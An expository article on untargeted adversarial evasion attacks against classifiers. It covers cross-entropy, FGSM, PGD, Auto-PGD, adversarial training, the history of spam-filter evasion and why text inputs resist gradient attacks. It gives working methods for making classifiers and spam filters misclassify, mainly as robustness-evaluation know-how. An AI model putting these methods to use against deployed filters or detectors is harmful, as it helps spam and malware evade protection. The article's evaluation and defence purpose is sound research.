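# Untargeted adversarial attacks that maximise cross-entropy, and their limits for text

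## Classifiers, cross-entropy and evasion attacks

An adversarial attack deliberately changes an input to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success. Attackers usually search the permitted inputs for one with a high cross-entropy loss, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Most of the well-known results concern images, whose pixel values can be changed by tiny amounts, unlike the words in a text.

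### Scores, probabilities and loss

A classifier takes an input $x$ and assigns it to one of several classes. A neural network does this by computing one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit.

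Suppose a model classifies photographs as cat, dog or fox, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the model predicts "cat". Adding 5 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

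The true label $y$ is the class to which the unmodified input really belongs. Cross-entropy comes from information theory, where it compares a reference distribution $q$ with a predicted distribution $p$ by the sum $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$. In classification the reference distribution puts all its weight on the true label, so every term but one vanishes:

$$L = -\log p_y$$

The logarithm is the natural one. For the cat photograph the loss is −log 0.665, or 0.41. Some other values:

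| Probability of the true label, $p_y$ | Cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$ |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |

The loss is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the right class, and it has no upper limit. Each halving of $p_y$ adds 0.69 to the loss, however small $p_y$ already is.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss, averaged over many labelled examples. An attacker tries to raise the loss by changing the input while the parameters stay fixed. If a slight change to the cat photograph moved the logits to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.0, the probability of "cat" would fall to 0.331, the loss would rise to 1.10, and the answer would become "dog" with probability 0.547.

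### The vocabulary of evasion

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks of this kind. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks first by when they happen. Poisoning attacks interfere with training, while evasion attacks modify the inputs to a trained model. The glossary defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" once the model is in use.

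The taxonomy's main text describes evasion more narrowly than its glossary does, as changing a sample's classification to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice". This fits only targeted attacks, which succeed when the classifier outputs a particular wrong class chosen in advance. The main text introduces untargeted attacks a few paragraphs later, where examples are "misclassified to any other incorrect class". The glossary's wording covers both kinds, so it is the better one to use here.

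A targeted attack needs a modified input $x'$ whose largest logit belongs to the target class $t$. An untargeted attack needs only that the largest logit belong to some class other than $y$. Every successful targeted attack therefore also succeeds as an untargeted one, so the untargeted attack is easier. With only two classes, the two goals are the same. Older security papers use different names. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call untargeted attacks "error-generic" and targeted attacks "error-specific", because security researchers already used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.

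An attack is only meaningful if changes to the input are limited, since anyone can get the answer "dog" by submitting a photograph of a dog. The perturbation set contains all the modified inputs that the attacker may use. Biggio and Roli call it the space of possible modifications and give the example of malware, where the attacker may add instructions that never run, but the program must still do its harm. For images, the set usually contains every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. The test's designer chooses the set and normally assumes that everything in it keeps the original's true label.

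Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is how fast the loss changes as each number in the input changes. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's output, which may be a full set of scores or just the final label. Still, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Biggio and Roli point out that a black-box attacker usually knows what task the model performs and has some idea which changes will affect the features it uses.

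Real attackers often don't use mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. White-box attacks remain the standard evaluation tool because testers want to know the worst that could happen.

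The usual result of such a test is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 images right, and the attack finds a successful modification for 400 of those, robust accuracy is 55%. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist in the perturbation set, so a weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high. Such overestimates are common. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones, including 13 that a single group of researchers circumvented.

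Biggio and Roli prefer to plot accuracy against attack strength, such as ε. They illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross, so the one that is more accurate on clean inputs is less accurate under a strong attack. Measuring accuracy at a single ε would not show this reversal.

### How images and texts enter a model

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for red, green and blue. Files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and software rescales it, often to the range from 0 to 1, before it enters the network. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a list of 150,528 numbers. On the 0 to 1 scale, an attacker can change any of them by 1/255 without visibly changing the picture. The stored values are discrete, but the steps between them are so small that attackers can treat the input as continuous and follow the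 gradient directly.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such nudges can affect a model. Suppose a score is calculated by multiplying each of $n$ input numbers by a weight and adding up the results. Moving every input by only ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, raises the score by ε$mn$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights.

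With the 150,528 inputs above, an average weight of 0.01 (a made-up but plausible value) and ε = 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5, compared with a gap of 1.0 between "cat" and "dog" in the earlier example. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 for their best-known picture, where it corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image. They argue that deep networks, though not plain weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same effect to occur, partly because designers choose near-linear components that are easy to train.

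For text, software first splits the input into tokens, which are words, word pieces or characters from a fixed list, often with tens of thousands of entries. The model has a table with one row per token and uses the token's position in the list to find its row. The row holds the token's embedding, a vector of real numbers, commonly several hundred, set during training. The model then computes logits from the embeddings much as it would from an image, and a white-box attacker can compute how the loss would change if an embedding changed slightly.

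An attacker who can only submit text cannot move an embedding slightly, because each token's embedding comes from a table with a fixed number of rows. In "the film was good", the attacker can change the last word to "fine", "bad" or the misspelling "goood" (which the software may split into several tokens), but no token lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine". Vassilev and colleagues name this discreteness as one of the two main difficulties of attacking language models. The other is that the new text must keep the meaning of the old.

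### From spam filters to deep networks

Despite these difficulties, text came first. Biggio and Roli complain that many papers date the field to 2014, when deep networks for images became its main subject. They trace it to 2004 and to spam. (Vassilev and colleagues list a theoretical forerunner from 1988.)

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes an attack on naive Bayes, then the standard method of spam filtering. The filter gives each word a number that measures how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate email, and blocks a message if the sum of its words' numbers exceeds a threshold. The attacker knows all these numbers and looks for the set of changes that brings the sum below the threshold with the least effort. Since a word is either changed or left alone, this is an integer programming problem of the knapsack type, in which one picks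 whole items subject to a limit on their total weight, and it involves no gradient.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, with a budget of 20 word changes per message. Without an attack, the filter missed 94 messages. It missed all 481 when the attacker could add innocent-looking words, and 408 when the attacker could only swap words for synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. They then built a filter that anticipated this attacker, and its misses fell to 93 with added words and 164 with synonyms. This defence relies on the filter's designer knowing the attacker's strategy and costs exactly.

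Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of a perfectly informed attacker unrealistic. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they tested less informed attackers on two filters trained with half a million messages from users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. The filters were a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, which, like naive Bayes, adds up word weights and compares the sum with a threshold, but learns the weights differently.

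Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, presumably because spammers had already been padding their messages with random words. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best such list for each filter, it took 112 added words to get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter and 149 words to get half past the maximum entropy filter, without any queries to either filter.

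An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes one word at a time until the filter's decision changes. This produces a message that the filter only just classifies as spam. The attacker then adds candidate words to it one at a time and lists each word that gets the message accepted. In today's terms, this is a black-box attack that uses only the final label.

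In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to search for adversarial inputs. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a conference paper they posted online in 2017). Their method follows the gradient of the detector's score towards the harmless side, and they applied it to linear models, support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), attacked deep networks for images. They looked for the change $r$ to an image $x$ with the smallest Euclidean length for which the network assigns $x + r$ to a chosen label $l$, while all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss on $l$, and searched over the weight. The review *Adversarial Attacks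 and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first attack on deep image classifiers.

This was a targeted attack, and it lowered the loss on a wrong label. An untargeted attack instead raises the loss on the true label, as Goodfellow and colleagues did a year later with their one-step fast gradient sign method.

The switch to maximising cross-entropy would have made no difference for early spam filters. These have two classes and compute a single score, so any change that makes a message look less like spam raises the loss on the label "spam", and the predicted label changes once the loss passes a fixed threshold. A network with a thousand classes has no such threshold. Changing the words can also change a message's meaning, in which case the new prediction may be correct. When does raising the loss on the true label produce a real error, meaning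 a wrong prediction for an input whose true label has stayed the same?

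## Maximising the loss on the true label

As an optimisation problem, an untargeted attack means choosing a change δ that keeps the input $x$ within the perturbation set $S$ and maximises the error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

$$\max_{x+\delta \in S} \; \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k z_k(x+\delta) \neq y\right]$$

Gradients don't help with this problem. The cat photograph from earlier has logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.0 for "fox". Suppose that brightening a few pixels slightly changes them to 1.99, 1.01 and 0.0. The answer is still "cat", so the error is still 0. Nearly every small change to nearly every image leaves the error unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The exceptions are inputs where the top two logits tie, because the error jumps from 0 to 1 there and has no gradient.

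Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, describe the usual way out, which attackers borrowed from ordinary training. They replace the error with a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity that does respond to small changes. The most common choice is the cross-entropy loss on the true label:

$$\max_{x+\delta \in S} \; -\log p_y(x+\delta)$$

The same brightening raises this loss from 0.408 to 0.413, so the attacker can tell it was a step in a useful direction. The loss only guides the search, so the attacker still has to check the predicted label at the end. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) warn that none of their methods is certain to produce a wrong answer.

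### The gradient with respect to the input

Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

When the logit $z_i$ rises, the logarithm on the right rises at the rate $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just the probability $p_i$. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the input:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

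Each $\nabla_x z_k$ gives, for each input value, how fast class $k$'s logit rises as that value rises. The factor $p_y - 1$ is negative, so following the first term lowers the true label's logit. The sum raises the logit of each wrong class in proportion to the probability the model already gives that class. For the cat photograph, the three factors are −0.335 for "cat", 0.245 for "dog" and 0.090 for "fox". The factors always add up to zero, because raising all the logits equally changes no probability.

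Since the attack pushes hardest towards the most likely wrong class, it tends to produce the mistake the model was already closest to making. Kurakin and colleagues saw this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where such attacks often made the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They found these errors uninteresting and designed a targeted attack on the least likely class instead. All the factors shrink towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1, so when the model is very confident in the true label, the computed gradient can round to exactly zero.

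The attacker computes the whole gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The backward pass uses backpropagation, which training also uses to compute the gradient with respect to the parameters.

### One step

The gradient describes how the loss behaves close to $x$. If it held throughout the perturbation set, the loss after a change δ would be

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

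where $g_i$ is the gradient for input value $i$. Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε. Each term of the sum then involves a different $\delta_i$ with its own limit, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. The best choice is $+\varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative, which adds $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$ to the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

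$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The fast gradient sign step solves the linearised problem exactly. For a two-class linear model it also solves the original problem, because the loss depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs and rises and falls with that sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With more classes or a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so the step is only an approximation.

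The sign comes from the shape of the perturbation set. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of δ, the best linear step is the gradient scaled to length ε. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), the manual for a widely used attack library, omits the sign from the FGSM formula. Taken literally, that formula would give a step whose size depends on how steep the loss is.

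This example applies the method to a made-up linear classifier with four input pixels. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, which all start at 0.50. The clean logits are again 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, and the step uses ε = 0.15.

| Pixel | "Cat" weight | "Dog" weight | "Fox" weight | Gradient of the loss | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1.16 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
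| 3 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −0.94 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

For pixel 1, the gradient is −0.335 × 3 + 0.245 × (−1) + 0.090 × 1 = −1.16, so the attacker darkens it. After the step, the logits are 1.1, 1.6 and 0.6, and the model predicts "dog". The loss rises from 0.41 to 1.18. The linear estimate of 0.91 was too low because the loss curves upwards between the two points.

A change of 0.15 is easy to see, but a much smaller change is enough in a larger image. Suppose that each of the four kinds of pixel occurs 100 times, with weights a tenth as large and constants added to keep the clean logits at 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. A step of ε = 0.015 then produces the same logits as the earlier attack, because the effects of the 400 small changes add up.

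Random noise of the same size would have little effect. In the 400-pixel image, the sign step shifts the gap between "cat" and "dog" by 1.5, whereas moving each pixel up or down by 0.015 at random typically shifts it by about 0.08, because most of the changes cancel out.

### The first results, and how large ε can be

Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A maxout network, a type of neural network then close to the state of the art, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

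These figures are now mainly of historical interest, partly because ε was so large. A shift of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness levels. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that people can still read the digits, since MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper. But in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who can move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey. They use this to dismiss an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

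Current tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, usually allow perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. That is still enough to defeat an undefended network. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that needs so little computation as support for their linear explanation, but there are now several others. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the images a network confidently assigns to a class spread across nearly all of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10's image space, while natural images of the class have only about 20 dimensions. Almost any image would then lie close to one that the network confidently assigns to another class. Their evidence includes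 a comparison of 18 networks, in which robust accuracy tended to be higher when the confidently assigned images had a lower dimension. FGSM doesn't depend on which explanation is right, as long as the loss keeps rising for a distance of ε.

In deep networks, a larger FGSM step often does not reduce accuracy further. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an image classifier, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. One FGSM step roughly halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest ε they tried, 2 brightness levels out of 255. Accuracy then stayed about the same until ε reached 32, and fell to nearly zero only as ε approached 128 and the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well.

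### Many steps

The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method. Mądry and colleagues made a version with random starting points the standard attack, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). (The "descent" refers to the negated loss.) It works as follows:

1. Pick a random point in the perturbation set as the starting image.
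2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted image.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations.

For a limit of ε per pixel, the projection clips each value. If a pixel starts at 100 and ε is 8, a step that takes it to 109 ends at 108. A pixel that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, the top of the scale.

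Kurakin and colleagues started from the clean image and changed each pixel by one brightness level at a time, for 10 iterations when ε was 8. Their method beat FGSM for every ε below 48 and made much finer changes. Starting from a random point instead lets the attacker repeat the search from different places, and an image counts as correctly classified only if every search fails.

More searching finds more errors. Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that they had trained to resist such attacks, with ε = 0.3 and steps of 0.01:

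| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, so the search could get stuck at a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, but with nearly equal losses. From this the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, though they did not rule out isolated higher peaks.

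PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a 2026 study of cybersecurity classifiers that take tables of numbers as input, found PGD to be the weaker attack, although it should be at least as strong. The study attributes this to using ten steps of 0.01 each, which can move a value by at most 0.1 even when ε is larger, whereas FGSM moves it by the full ε in one step. PGD overtook FGSM once the steps were 0.05 or longer.

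If the steps are too long, the search can keep jumping back and forth across a maximum, because a sign step moves every pixel by the full α even where the loss is almost flat. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that this rule can fail to converge even on convex problems, the easiest kind. Mądry and colleagues used signs anyway because they make the step size simpler to choose.

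*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used a typical recent set-up to attack small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The attack took 20 steps of ε/4 each, with three random starts, and the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. The average loss curves looked similar for defended networks with quite different robust accuracies, but the number of steps before the first wrong answer separated them more clearly.

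### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many overestimates of robustness on badly chosen settings, including the fixed step size. Their variant, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the attack, and the tester chooses only the number of iterations.

Auto-PGD's first step has size 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, so it can cross the whole perturbation set. To add momentum, each update combines 75% of an ordinary projected step with 25% of the previous move, then projects again.

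In a run of 100 iterations, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size at checkpoints after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations. The early checkpoints are further apart, which leaves more time to explore before the step size shrinks. The algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. To avoid cycling, it also halves the step size if it left it unchanged at the last checkpoint and has found no higher loss since.

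Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step, it goes back to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. A shorter step makes the search more local, so it makes sense to search around the best image found. With ε at 8 brightness levels, the step starts at 16 levels and can shrink to 8, 4, 2, 1 and then fractions of a level. The attack outputs the best image it found, which may not be the last.

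Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 defended models, maximising cross-entropy each time. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.84% under the strongest fixed-step version and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. But the best fixed step varied from model to model, and a tester who uses Auto-PGD doesn't have to look for it. Auto-PGD did worse mostly on models where the very large step of 2ε worked best, probably because those defences made the gradient misleading and large jumps amounted to a random search.

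These tests also bear on the conjecture that PGD finds nearly the highest loss available. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had published, Auto-PGD reduced the reported robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.75%, so better optimisation found only a few more errors. On their MNIST network, an attack that uses no gradients reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for Auto-PGD.

Croce and Hein therefore combined Auto-PGD with other attacks in a package called AutoAttack, which counts an image as an error if any of the attacks succeeds. AutoAttack is still in regular use. *NERO-Net* (2026) calls such combinations of attacks standard practice, since computing the exact robust accuracy is usually infeasible, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack and Auto-PGD in detail.

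### The same maximisation inside training

Adversarial training defends a network by training it on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write it as a maximisation inside a minimisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x+\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over labelled examples. For each batch of images, the trainer first holds θ fixed and runs PGD to raise the loss, then holds the modified images fixed and adjusts θ to lower it. Danskin's theorem justifies this alternation, because it shows that the parameter gradient at the worst-case image also gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold, since networks aren't differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues the loss on attacked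 images fell steadily.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut their maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues tested whether the protection extends to stronger attacks. They trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 in different ways and measured its accuracy with ε at 8 brightness levels:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
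|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, which is a warning sign. Mądry and colleagues explain that a one-step attack produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to recognise them. The same network had no resistance to PGD, yet an evaluation that used only FGSM would have ranked it as the most robust of the three.

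### What images make possible

All these attacks need a gradient at every image they pass through. A network computes its logits from pixel values by additions, multiplications and simple functions, so it accepts any image whose pixel values are in range, including images that no camera would produce. The gradient is undefined at the kinks in those functions, but the kinks occupy so little of the space that attackers ignore them.

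The attack also needs a fast way to project the changed input back into the perturbation set. With a limit per pixel, the projection takes one comparison with each bound for every input value. With a limit on Euclidean length, the attacker scales any change longer than ε down to length ε.

Finally, small steps have to lead to permitted inputs. The set of images within ε of the original has no gaps, because any blend of two permitted images is also permitted. If ε is a whole number of brightness levels, the attacker can round every pixel at the end and the image will still be in the set.

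## Minimising the negated loss: what the change of sign does and does not change

Optimisers built for training neural networks minimise a loss, so an attacker can use one for an untargeted attack by minimising the negated cross-entropy, $\log p_y$. This is the same attack as maximising the cross-entropy, and papers use both forms. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) maximises the loss, while *GAP++* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) minimises its negative.

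The gradient of $-L$ is $-\nabla_x L$, and descent moves against the gradient, so a sign step of size α on the negated loss is

$$x - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x(-L)) = x + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The minus sign from negating the loss cancels the minus sign in gradient descent. The projection back into the perturbation set doesn't involve the loss, so every iteration ends at the same image in both versions. The same holds for Adam, which divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Negating the loss reverses the sign of the first average and leaves the second unchanged. In Auto-PGD, the programmer must also change the tests that decide when to halve the step, so that they check whether the loss fell instead of whether it rose.

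Targeted attacks contain a minus sign with another meaning. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the fast gradient sign step towards a target class $t$ as

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x(-\log p_t))$$

The targeted step differs from the untargeted step in both the label and the direction. Changing only one produces a useless attack. Descending on −log $p_{\text{cat}}$ raises the probability the model assigns to "cat" for the cat photograph, and ascending on −log $p_{\text{dog}}$ lowers the probability of "dog".

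### Only the targeted loss has a floor

A targeted attack minimises −log $p_t$, which cannot fall below 0 because no probability exceeds 1. If the loss is below 0.69, $p_t$ is above one half and the attack has succeeded.

An untargeted attack minimises log $p_y$, the negated cross-entropy loss, which has no lower bound. Limiting the perturbation does bound it, since a network with continuous outputs has a maximum loss within ε of the image. But that maximum differs from image to image and the attacker doesn't know it in advance, so the attacker can't tell from the loss when to stop. Attacks therefore run for a set number of steps or until the predicted label changes.

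The slopes of the two losses differ in the same way. The targeted loss has a slope of magnitude $1 - p_t$ with respect to the target's logit, which shrinks to 0 as the attack succeeds. The corresponding magnitude for the untargeted loss is $1 - p_y$, which grows to 1. Unless something else limits them, targeted attacks slow down after they succeed, while untargeted attacks push hardest on inputs that the model already gets wrong.

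This extra push helps against defences that add randomness to the network. Such a network can give the same image different labels on different runs, so an image that is only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary may be classified correctly next time. Croce and Hein point out that maximising cross-entropy helps against these defences because it lowers the model's confidence in the right class. In all nine of their tests on six randomised models, three of them at two values of ε, Auto-PGD found more errors with cross-entropy than with a loss built from differences between logits.

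Because the negated loss has no lower bound, adding it to a targeted loss causes trouble. Mao and colleagues train a network to produce perturbations for any image, and want it to handle both targeted and untargeted attacks. They write the untargeted loss as a negated cross-entropy summed over all images (with the model's original prediction in place of the true label), then call it incompatible with the targeted loss because one objective is a maximisation and the other a minimisation. But the minus sign already turns the maximisation into a minimisation, so they could add the two losses.

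The bounds give a better reason to keep the two losses separate. An image whose true label has fallen to a probability of one in ten billion contributes −23.03 to the total, enough to cancel the targeted losses of ten other images on which the target has reached only 10%. Training could therefore lower the total by pushing the true label's probability ever closer to zero on some images while the targeted attacks stay poor. For untargeted attacks, Mao and colleagues instead use the least likely class as the target, so neither loss can fall below 0. They report slightly more errors than an earlier method that also targeted the least likely class, but they did not compare their approach with the negated loss.

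### Two classes, and the complement loss

With two classes, the target can only be the other class, so $p_t = 1 - p_y$. The targeted attack minimises $-\log(1 - p_y)$ and the untargeted attack maximises $-\log p_y$. Lowering $p_y$ improves both objectives, so the input in the perturbation set with the smallest $p_y$ is the best one for both attacks.

The formula −log(1 − $p_y$) also applies to more than two classes, where $1 - p_y$ is the total probability of all the wrong classes. This loss, called the complement loss, falls as that total rises. Like a targeted loss, it can't go below 0, but it has no specific target class.

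Both losses depend on the logits through a single number. The log-sum-exp of the wrong classes' logits is $\log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}$, a smooth stand-in for the largest of them. Subtracting it from the true label's logit gives the soft margin:

$$m = z_y - \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_y}$ turns it into $p_y = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, and hence

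$$-\log p_y = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad -\log(1 - p_y) = \log(1 + e^{m})$$

The cat photograph has logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox". The log-sum-exp of the "dog" and "fox" logits is 1.31, so $m$ is 0.69 and the formula gives a $p_y$ of 0.665, as before.

When $m$ falls by a small amount, the cross-entropy loss rises at the rate $1 - p_y$ and the complement loss falls at the rate $p_y$:

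| Soft margin $m$ | $p_y$ | Cross-entropy loss | Its rate, $1 - p_y$ | Complement loss | Its rate, $p_y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 10.00005 | 0.99995 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 10.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Cross-entropy is almost flat where the model is confidently right and steep where it is confidently wrong, and the reverse is true of the complement loss.

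### Why the sign step is the same

By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the input are

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y) = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x m, \qquad \nabla_x(-\log(1 - p_y)) = p_y\,\nabla_x m$$

Raising the cross-entropy loss and lowering the complement loss both mean moving along $-\nabla_x m$. In the four-pixel classifier from the previous section, $-\nabla_x m$ is −3.46 for pixel 1. Multiplying it by $1 - p_y$ gives −1.16, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and multiplying it by $p_y$ gives −2.30, the gradient of the negated complement loss. Both gradients are negative, so both attacks darken the pixel by ε.

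The argument covers any function $h$ of the loss with a positive slope. The gradient of $h(L)$ is $h'(L)\,\nabla_x L$, and the positive factor $h'(L)$ doesn't change the sign of any component. An attacker could therefore maximise the squared loss, $1 - p_y$ or $-m$ instead of $L$ and get the same adversarial image from FGSM or PGD. This also holds when the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length, because the attacker then rescales the gradient to a fixed length.

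The result extends to Auto-PGD. Its rules depend only on whether the loss rose and which image has had the highest loss, and applying an increasing function to the loss changes neither. Its momentum combines past movements of the image, which are also the same. But an optimiser that averages gradients over several iterations, such as Adam, gives longer gradients more weight. It could therefore take different paths on cross-entropy and on the complement loss, even though negating either loss and minimising it would leave the path unchanged.

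All this assumes exact arithmetic.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

Most networks run in single precision, which stores each number with about seven significant digits. The smallest number above 1 that it can represent is roughly 1.00000012, and anything less than halfway there rounds back to 1. Calculating $p_y$ requires adding $e^{-m}$ to 1. Once $m$ exceeds about 16.6, $e^{-m}$ is smaller than 0.00000006 and the sum rounds to 1, so the computed $p_y$ is exactly 1, and both the loss and the factor $1 - p_y$ are exactly 0.

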